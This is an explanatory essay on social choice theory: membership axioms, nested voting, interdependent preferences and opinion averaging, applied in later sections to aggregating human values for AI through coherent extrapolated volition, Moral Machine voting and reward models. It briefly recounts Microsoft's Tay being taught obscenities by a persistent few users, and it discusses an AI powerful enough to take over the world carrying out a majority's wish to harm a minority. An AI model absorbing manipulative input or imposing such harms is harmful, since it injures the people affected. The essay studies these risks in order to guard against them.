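Kasher and Rubinstein believed that all five conditions were necessary. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, found mistakes in two of the examples meant to show this. In one, the rule admits only people who name themselves and nobody else. This rule was supposed to violate only monotonicity, but if everyone in a group of three names both Ines and Tom, it admits nobody, which also violates consensus. Sung and Dimitrov proved that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough to give the result and imply the other two conditions.

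The liberal principle is stronger than it sounds, because independence extends its effect from the extreme cases it concerns to all the others. Kasher and Rubinstein think the principle may suit political groups better than professional ones. For example, few patients would want a hospital to let people decide for themselves whether they were surgeons. Kasher's method meets every condition except the liberal principle.

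Other conditions produce less attractive rules. If everyone agrees that some people are members and some aren't, we might require the official list to include at least one person and exclude at least one. Majority voting can violate this requirement. When each of three people names a different pair from among the three, everyone gets two votes and nobody is excluded. If we also require consensus and make each person's status depend only on the opinions about that person, one individual must decide the whole list. If people must instead be sorted into any number of unnamed groups, consensus and a similar independence condition lead to an oligarchy, in which two people belong together only if every oligarch thinks so.

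None of these theorems answers Whelan, because the model starts with a fixed set of people who make the lists. Under self-definition, the verdict on Ines at least doesn't depend on who the other judges are. In the village, however, this rule would count anyone who claimed to be an owner as one.

### Groups as members of groups

Some groups have other groups as members, as a federation has states. Suppose nine voters live in three districts and choose between X and Y. Each district votes, and the option that wins most districts wins overall.

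| District | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | X |
| Centre | 2 | 1 | X |
| South | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Total | 4 | 5 | X, by two districts to one |

X wins with four votes out of nine because it wins two districts narrowly and loses the third completely. If one of X's supporters in the north swapped homes with a Y supporter in the south, Y would win two districts, even though nobody had changed their mind.

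More levels allow smaller minorities to win. If three regions each contain three districts of three voters, 8 voters out of 27 can be enough, or about 30 percent. With five levels of three, 32 out of 243 can be enough, or about 13 percent. Larger districts also allow smaller minorities to win. With 101 districts of 101 voters, an option can win with just over a quarter of the votes.

A group could also get its own vote in addition to its members' votes. The owners prefer the wall to the playground by 10 to 7. If the village also gave every club a vote, and the seven who want the playground ran four clubs, the playground would win by 11 to 10. Seven people can form 120 clubs of two or more, so the village would soon have to decide which clubs count, which is the boundary problem again.

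Giving the clubs votes would count some villagers twice, as would giving the choir a separate row, so a group's vote needs some other justification. The river committee may have spent a winter measuring the water, which is a reason to listen to its report, but it can deliver that report without an extra vote. If a group has well-being of its own, that could be a better reason to give it a vote.

The case for separate votes is stronger when two groups are deciding whether to bind themselves to each other. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held separate referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, so either electorate could refuse. In a combined count, the larger electorate could have outvoted the smaller. Separate votes didn't avoid the boundary problem, though. Arrhenius notes that an old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland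 alone, and that a nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary.

A group can also have decisions of its own. Miller argues that we should settle together who votes, where the decision applies, and which issues the voters may decide. Oxford's city council decides on rubbish collection in Oxford but not on health services. Similarly, the village could let the people by the river decide how to maintain their own footpath, without giving them extra weight in the decision about the plot.

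### When each person's satisfaction includes the other's

The villagers' values can also refer to one another. Suppose the village repairs Mina's roof, which is worth 10 to her own interests and nothing to Omar's. Each of them also counts half of the other's satisfaction as part of their own, so Mina's satisfaction depends on Omar's, which in turn depends on hers.

This looks like another regress, but we can solve it. Let *m* be Mina's satisfaction and *o* be Omar's:

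*m* = 10 + ½*o*

*o* = 0 + ½*m*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *m* = 10 + ¼*m*, so *m* is about 13.3 and *o* is about 6.7. We can also follow the chain step by step. Mina's 10 gives Omar 5, which gives Mina another 2.5, which gives Omar another 1.25, and so on. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the totals approach 13.3 and 6.7.

If each gives the other's satisfaction full weight, the equations become *m* = 10 + *o* and *o* = *m*, so *m* = 10 + *m*, which no finite number satisfies. Mina's 10 is added to each total in turn without shrinking, so both totals grow forever. If each gives the other double weight, the equations have a solution, but it is absurd. Mina gets about −3.3 and Omar about −6.7, even though the repair harms nobody and each is glad of the other's satisfaction.

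The economist Theodore Bergstrom studied systems of this kind for any number of people. Let *v* be the list of everyone's own interests, *u* the list of their total satisfactions, and *A* a table of the weights that each person gives to each of the others. Then *u* = *v* + *Au*, and the solution is

*u* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*v*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The formula makes sense if the chain *v* + *Av* + *A*²*v* + … settles down. With no negative weights, it always does if the weights that each person gives to others add up to less than 1.

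This condition is hard to meet in a large group. If each of the seventeen villagers gave every other villager's satisfaction a weight of one-tenth, the weights would add up to 1.6 and the totals would grow without limit. If the weights were equal, each would have to be below one-sixteenth. The totals can grow this way because people care about each other's *total* satisfaction. If Mina and Omar each counted half of the other's own interests and nothing else from the other, their totals would be 10 and 5, and no chain would start.

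### Counting values about other people

Suppose the village now adds up everyone's satisfaction. Repairing Mina's roof produces a total of 20, twice its value to her. If Mina and Omar care equally about each other, repairing Omar's roof also counts double, so their concern for each other doesn't affect which repair has the higher total.

Counting people's values about other people's values can change the recommendation if some people are better liked than others. Suppose Mina and Omar each count half of Ruth's satisfaction as their own, and nobody counts anyone else's. A repair worth 6 to Ruth then adds 6 for her and 3 for each of the others, a total of 12, which beats a repair worth 10 to Mina. Ruth gets the money because the others care about her, although Mina needs it more. If Mina and Omar disliked Ruth and gave her satisfaction a weight of minus one-half, their displeasure would cancel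 her 6 points, and her interests would count for nothing.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to totals of this kind. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about what we ourselves have or do, from *external preferences*, about what other people should have. Utilitarians claim to count everyone equally, but if they count external preferences, how much a person's interests matter depends on how others feel about that person. Dworkin proposed leaving external preferences out. The village would then compare 6 with 10 and repair Mina's roof.

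The proposal deals well with malice. Arrhenius similarly holds that my disgust at what you read gives me no say in what you read, even if it seriously lowers my well-being. Preferences about other people's private business also cause Sen's liberal paradox. But these preferences are hard to separate from preferences about one's own life. A father who wants a playground for his children has a preference about other people, yet the playground would change his own life too. Lagerspetz sees a similar problem in deciding which harms should give people a vote. The definition has to exclude a fundamentalist's distress about the neighbours' relationships without letting officials decide what is really good for people.

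Excluding generous preferences creates another problem. Suppose the village can repair only one roof, and the repair would benefit Mina by 10 or Omar by 8. Mina also gives Omar's satisfaction a weight of 1.5, while he gives hers none. She therefore values repairing her own roof at 10 and repairing his at 12, while he values them at 0 and 8. Both want the village to repair Omar's roof, but summing only their personal preferences favors Mina's by 10 to 8, so Dworkin's proposal conflicts with the Pareto condition.

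It would also disregard the view of a childless villager who thinks a playground would be best for the village. Disregarding that view may be right when the village is adding up interests, though even then the village might let Mina give up her claim. It makes little sense when the village is combining value judgments, which are supposed to take other people into account.

An opinion about someone's welfare also differs from a wish about it. Kamaga (2006), in *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, asks how to combine everyone's estimates of everyone's welfare. Suppose Ines rates her own welfare at 4 with the clinic and 2 with the wall, Tom rates hers at 3 with the clinic and 5 with the wall, and all other estimates are the same for both options. If the village weights all estimates equally, these ratings add up to 7 for each option, so the options tie. If it gives more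 weight to people's estimates of their own welfare, it chooses the clinic.

Kamaga shows that if two options tie whenever a person and someone else disagree about which is better for that person, whatever the sizes of the numbers, then every option ties with every other. Suppose X and Y differ only in that Ines rates her own welfare higher with X. With a third option, Z, Ines rates her welfare lower than with X or Y, while Tom rates it higher. Z ties with both X and Y, so X and Y must tie with each other, even though Ines thinks X is better for her and nobody thinks it is worse for anyone.

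Kamaga also describes a rule that adds up only people's estimates of their own welfare. This guards against paternalism, but it discards information. For example, if Tom is Ines's doctor, his estimate of her welfare may be better than hers.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a method for people who judge how reliable each other's opinions are. Suppose Mina thinks the next flood will rise 90 centimetres above the riverbank, and Omar thinks 30. Mina weights her own estimate at 0.8 and Omar's at 0.2, while Omar weights Mina's at 0.4 and his own at 0.6. Each replaces their estimate with their weighted average of the two, and they repeat this with the same weights.

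| Round | Mina | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 78 | 54 | 24 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 71.28 | 67.44 | 3.84 |

Both estimates approach 70, with each round shrinking the gap between them to 40 percent of its previous size. The final value is two-thirds of Mina's original estimate plus one-third of Omar's. Mina's estimate counts twice as much because Omar gives her twice as much weight as she gives him.

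Estimates don't always converge. If Mina and Omar each give the other no weight, they stay at 90 and 30. The same happens if a village splits into two camps that ignore each other. If Mina and Omar each give the other all the weight, they swap estimates every round and never agree. With fixed weights, a group is sure to converge if a chain of positive weights leads from each person to every other and at least one person gives some weight to their own estimate.

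Lehrer and Wagner thought members should accept the result because their own weights commit them to it. If Mina gives Omar's estimate a weight of 0.2, she thinks it contains some information. It would then be inconsistent of her to keep her own estimate at 90, because that would treat his as worthless.

This is a good argument for the first round, if Mina's weight measures how much she should learn from Omar, but a weaker one for the second. When Omar moves to 54, he hasn't measured the river again. His new figure is a mixture of the same two estimates, which Mina has already taken into account, so if she averages again, she may be counting his evidence twice. Lehrer and Wagner could reply that later rounds use a different kind of information, about whom each person trusts to judge other people's reliability. But then Mina needs a reason to use the same weights for that, since she might trust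 Omar's judgment about rivers but not about other people's reliability.

The arithmetic also produces agreement when the weights are foolish. If Omar has studied floods for years and Mina only sounds confident, they still converge on 70, which is closer to her figure than to his. Their agreement is evidence about the flood only if the weights match each person's reliability. The village might still use the method as a fair compromise, particularly if the numbers record how high people *want* the wall to be. The members would then be accepting a procedure, and anyone who thought it unfair could reject it without contradicting themselves.

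The weights also partly determine who belongs. Suppose Ruth joins and gives some weight to Mina and Omar, but neither gives any to her. All three then converge on 70 whatever Ruth thought at first, so she is a member whose opinion has no effect on the group's conclusion.

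## Attempts to compute a collective verdict from real people's values

The village's seventeen rankings were given, but real people's values have to be collected. Most of the researchers who have tried to work from real people's values were designing automated systems, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, whose choices affect people who disagree about what those choices should be.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI system can't simply follow society's values, because society has no single aggregate view until somebody decides whose values count (*standing*), how to find out what those values are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

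The result can depend on whose values are counted, how they are measured and how they are combined. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, so a system that consults only today's adults leaves out most of those it may affect. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6 percent, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives it no value at all, and much of the variation seems to have come from differences in method. A car that learned from an environmentalist who drives fast would learn different values from her driving than from her answers to a questionnaire. As for aggregation, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so a persistent few taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want.

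Letting the system work all this out for itself runs into the boundary problem, because deciding who gets a say requires a group that already has one. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Deferring to society may reduce how far designers impose their own views, but Baum concludes that they still have to make the ethical decisions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

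In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI powerful enough to take over the world should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and "had grown up farther together". The proposal turns an ideal-advisor theory into a design for an AI, though nobody has built one.

The proposal counts the values of all humankind, on the ground that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". It measures people's values by predicting what they would want after reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Yudkowsky expected people who reflected together to become nicer. Baum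 replies that groups are also prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

Yudkowsky suggested that when people's values are combined, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. This requires a common scale for the strength of different people's preferences, and some values are hard to measure on any such scale. If one person thinks heavy pollution is forbidden whatever the benefit, and another thinks the same about restricting how people drive, both values might count as infinitely strong, and adding them up could not produce a verdict. Capping the strengths would produce one, but it would misrepresent what both people believe.

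### A voting system for self-driving cars

Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors built a working prototype on a narrower question, and described it in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. About 1.3 million people had made some 18 million choices there, or 14 each on average. The system works in four steps:

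1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each person, which scores any outcome by features such as how many people die, how old they are and whether they were crossing legally.
3. Average all the individual models into one.
4. In a new dilemma, use the averaged model to predict how the public would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

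Noothigattu and co-authors proved that, with the averaged model, a broad class of voting rules, including the Borda count, all pick the option with the highest average score. The choice of rule no longer matters, but only because the averaging in the third step already determines the result. If the fitted models reproduced the village's scores, all of these rules would pick the flood wall, even though a Borda count of the villagers' actual rankings picks the clinic.

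This difference rarely mattered in the Moral Machine data. The averaged model chose the same option as a vote using all 1.3 million individual models about 98 percent of the time with two options, and about 95 percent with ten. Averaging therefore lost little information, but these figures don't show whether the individual models were accurate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, later fitted a similar model to each of 200 Moral Machine visitors, who had made an average of 69 choices each. It correctly predicted only 60 percent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Errors about individuals may cancel out in an average over a million people, but they matter more if the aim is to protect a particular person.

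### Training on human comparisons

Chatbot developers already combine people's values on a large scale, often without describing it that way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, paid raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey recent work on what this does when raters disagree. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

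1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where *r* is the score. Fitting the model adjusts each score until the answer's predicted average rate of winning against other answers equals its actual rate. An answer that wins more often therefore gets a higher score. The average rate of winning is just the Borda count in another form, so training ranks answers as a Borda count would. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each answer any score. Real reward models have neither, so they match the Borda count only approximately.

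If the seventeen villagers were the raters and the three uses of the plot were the answers, the clinic would win 56 percent of its comparisons, the playground 53 percent and the wall 41 percent. The clinic would score highest, although eleven of the seventeen prefer the playground. Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of scoring favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That can help a minority that would strongly object to the majority's favourite, but it can also favour bland answers.

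Many developers treat disagreement among raters as noise, so before training they replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Training then works like Copeland's method, which gives a three-way tie in the village.

Hidden differences between raters cause a more serious problem. The usual data don't record who made which choice or how much they cared. When thirteen villagers prefer the clinic to the wall and four prefer the wall, the reward model fits the result as if all seventeen had the same moderate preference for the clinic and sometimes answered at random. But the four care so much more that the wall has the higher total when strength of preference is counted. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The developer would have to ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice, or at least record who made each one.

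Two other features of the method can magnify such errors. First, as with any Borda count, the result depends on which answers are on the list. If somebody adds a second, slightly smaller playground, which everyone ranks just below the first, the original playground beats the clinic by 35 Borda points to 25. A chatbot can produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the raters may see a list that is unbalanced in this way. Second, later training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where β sets how strongly the scores count. A gap of 0.1 between two scores multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 1.1 if β is 1, but by about 20 if β is 30.

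### Who gains and who is harmed

The Borda result describes how training ranks answers, but not how much each person gains or loses from the system's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure those gains and losses against a system that chooses between each pair of options at random. They count anyone who does worse than under random choice as harmed.

If each person scores options by a weighted sum of fixed features, and the system faces the same mix of questions in training and in use, then standard training provably gives everyone, on average, what they would get if a randomly drawn rater answered each question. This is a *random dictatorship* if each rater is equally likely to be drawn and always chooses the option they prefer.

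Suppose a chatbot repeatedly chooses between blunt and gentle replies. Nine users each rate a blunt reply 2 points better than a gentle one, and a tenth rates it 6 points worse. The table compares four rules for choosing. Two of them maximise the total subject to a *harm floor*, a level below which no user's gain or loss may fall.

| Rule | Blunt replies | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
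| Highest total | 100% | +1 | −3 | 6 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% | +0.8 | −2.4 | 4.8 |
| Harm floor of −1 | 67% | +0.33 | −1 | 2 |
| Harm floor of 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a harm floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Here the tenth user's weight has to triple so that his 6-point loss balances the other nine users' total gain of 18. Protecting him completely means the others give up that entire gain.

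A random dictatorship treats a minority worst when its members have much more at stake. If the tenth user lost 30 points from a blunt reply, the highest total would come from always being gentle. The random dictatorship would still be blunt 90 percent of the time, for a total of −4.8. There is no limit to how bad this can get in theory, so Wojtowicz and colleagues checked four sets of real choices:

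- **Kidneys:** people chose which of two patients should get a transplant, based on five features such as time spent waiting. Each made roughly 400 choices.
- **Food:** 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about where to send donations.
- **Chatbot answers:** 2,387 raters from a survey of five countries compared answers, which the researchers described by 15 features.
- **Trolley problems:** visitors to the Moral Machine chose whom to spare.

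A random dictatorship fell short of the highest possible total by 15.7 percent for kidneys, 26.0 percent for chatbot answers, 31.0 percent for food and 41.8 percent for trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. People mostly agreed about which features counted in a patient's or a charity's favour and differed over how much, but they often wanted opposite things for chatbot answers and trolley problems. None of the four sets had a few people with enormous stakes facing an almost indifferent majority.

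With the chatbot answers, some raters were worse off than under random choice whether the system maximised the total, used standard training or followed a random dictatorship. A harm floor removed these harms by design, but raising it reduced the average gain. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. Exactly who reduces whose gain is less certain. Estimates of these effects from two random halves of each person's choices had a correlation of only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for trolley problems, compared with 0.90 for kidneys.

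So maximising the total, the rule most often defended as serving everybody's interests, can harm particular people even when the only decision is which answer a chatbot should give. The study also gives a reason to accept some loss in the total, which is that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want under a random dictatorship. Under standard training, raters whose choices are partly random can gain by exaggerating how sure they are.

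### Combining whole systems of values

Choices between two patients or two answers reveal little about people's reasons. Another approach is to survey people on how important they find general values, such as tradition or safety, and try to combine their responses into a value system for the group.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, do this in two stages. They first combine people's preferences between ethical principles, and then use the resulting principle to combine their values. A number *p* represents the principle. The group's position is the one that minimises

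(|*x*₁ − *g*|^*p* + |*x*₂ − *g*|^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

where each *x* is one person's position and *g* is the group's. Suppose seven villagers want a wall 1 metre high, six want 2 metres and four want 5. With *p* = 1, which Trevorrow and Ajmeri call utilitarian, the method minimises the total distance and recommends the median, 2 metres. With *p* = 2, it recommends the mean, about 2.3 metres. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, and the recommendation is 3 metres, halfway between the extremes. They call this egalitarian. It protects whoever is furthest away, but it also lets one villager who asks for a 9-metre wall raise the recommendation to 5 metres. A majority for one height always wins when *p* = 1.

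Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on answers to the European Social Survey, combined with views on hypothetical policies. They report that it represented people better and more fairly than the alternatives when people's favoured principles matched their personal values. It also did better when the test counted people's satisfaction with the principle itself. This is encouraging for a group that cares how it decides, though the second test favours a method that asks about principles. The method also doesn't resolve the regress about choosing a rule. The designers stop it by averaging the results of many principles to find the one to use, and the members have no say in that step.

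Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, question whether a group should aim for a single agreement. In their example, four friends rate a private car and a shared one from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend gives the private car 7 on everything and another gives it 1. Their average rating is 4, which represents neither of them.

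Their method lets several agreements form. Each person states a value system and how far they will move from it. The method links people with similar systems, then repeatedly moves each person towards the average of those they are linked to, while their original views pull them back. It drops a link if the agreement would take someone past their limit. People resist change more on the values they care about most. A friend who gives safety a weight of 0.6 loses about three times as much from a one-point change in a safety rating as a friend who gives it 0.3.

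Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this approach to a public consultation and a European survey of values, and found that the resulting agreements were substantially closer to people's own value systems than a single agreement was. We should expect some improvement, because several averages can always fit a divided population at least as well as one. Minorities benefit because they don't have to join an agreement they find unacceptable. But if the four friends have to travel together, they still need to choose one car, and the clusters face the same problem as the village's three blocs.

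| Attempt | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humankind | Predicted views after reflection | Strengths, or later bargaining |
| Voting system for cars | Visitors to a website | Choices between two outcomes | Average of individual models |
| Standard chatbot training | Paid raters | Choices between two answers | Roughly a Borda count |
| Hierarchical method | Survey respondents | Questionnaires | A principle derived from members' views |
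| Cluster method | Survey and consultation participants | Questionnaires and choices | One agreement per cluster |

Apart from the first, which has only been proposed, these attempts mainly counted the values of people whose data were available. Pedestrians who never visited the Moral Machine had no say in how a car should treat them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people affected by a system should influence every stage of its development, including whether to build it, and should decide democratically how much weight each group gets. They suggest a deliberative council advised by experts. Somebody would still have to choose the council's members, so the boundary problem would remain.

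### Is a group's verdict safe for its members?

Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposed goals for powerful AI systems, thinks individuals are in danger whichever rule is used to combine their values. A person and a group are different kinds of thing, so doing what the group wants may be terrible for the person. Cederborg compares this with an AI that does what one man, Gregg, wants. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and discard his body, the AI will destroy every one of his cells, even though it has interpreted his wishes correctly.

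Several familiar rules let a majority harm a minority if an AI can carry out any verdict without effort or risk. Suppose 51 percent of people agree on everything and would mildly like the other 49 percent to suffer. Any rule that always picks a Condorcet winner will select that outcome. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak wish would probably not risk a civil war over it, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove the risk.

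Adding up strengths can also go wrong if the rule first rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance. If there are a million options, someone who gives one of them 1 and the rest 0 has a very small variance, so rescaling stretches that gap to 1,000 units. A person whose scores are spread evenly has a total range of only about 3.5 units, so the first person could outweigh nearly 290 such people for whom that option was the worst possible. Relative utilitarianism prevents this by rescaling by range instead, so two of those people would be enough to outvote the first person.

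A later version of Yudkowsky's proposal tried to protect minorities through bargaining. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate on the assumption that if they fail to agree, one randomly chosen person will decide everything. Cederborg objects that this gives people more bargaining power the more they want to hurt others. Suppose that in a group of ten, nine people would each choose an outcome worth 10 to all nine, while the tenth, Bill, would choose one worth −100 to each of them. Without an agreement, each of the nine can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so they will accept any deal better than that. If Bill would instead choose an outcome worth −1,000 to each of them, they will accept anything better than −91.

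One proposed remedy is to let the delegates consider only options that leave nobody worse off than if the AI had never existed. Cederborg thinks that with billions of people, no option would pass. Somebody will regard any powerful AI that fails to punish heretics as an intolerable evil, and some heretic will object to being punished. The conflict can also arise without malice, as when two people each think a powerful AI has a sacred duty to rebuild a ruined temple, but disagree about which of two temples should get the only surviving stones.

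Critics of this argument reply that people might give up such demands after reflection, and that a powerful AI would have so many options that some compromise would probably suit everyone. Cederborg answers that one person on each side who won't change their mind is enough to block any compromise, however many options there are. This seems right if the rule gives every objection an absolute veto, but that is a good reason not to use such a rule.

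Cederborg's own condition is that each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences *about her* the AI adopts. In one example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everybody else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. They all agree about everything else and care equally about this issue. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, which violates the condition. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both serve a group's will and meet the condition, and that people should reject the goal of serving a group's will.

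A defender of collective decisions can accept the verdict about Dave without accepting that conclusion. A group can limit its own power, as it does with a constitution, and a harm floor is one such limit. Cederborg could say that a procedure with these limits no longer does what the group wants, but then the disagreement is partly about words. However, a floor protects Dave only if an unwanted change to his character counts as a harm, and somebody else may decide what counts. Dave would have a say in that decision if he had influence over preferences about himself.

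Another reply is that developers are more likely to build systems that follow their operators' instructions, so nobody needs to settle what a group wants. Cederborg answers that the operators could later use such a system to build a second one that serves a group. They might then have little time to examine the plan for it.

The condition is also hard to apply when people's lives are closely connected. Like Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences, it requires us to decide which preferences are about a particular person. Dave's knuckles are an easy case. But if four villagers will lose their homes in a flood and the other thirteen prefer a clinic to a wall, that preference is in one sense about a building and in another about what happens to the four. Giving the four a special say over the choice would protect them, but the people who need the clinic could ask for the same protection.
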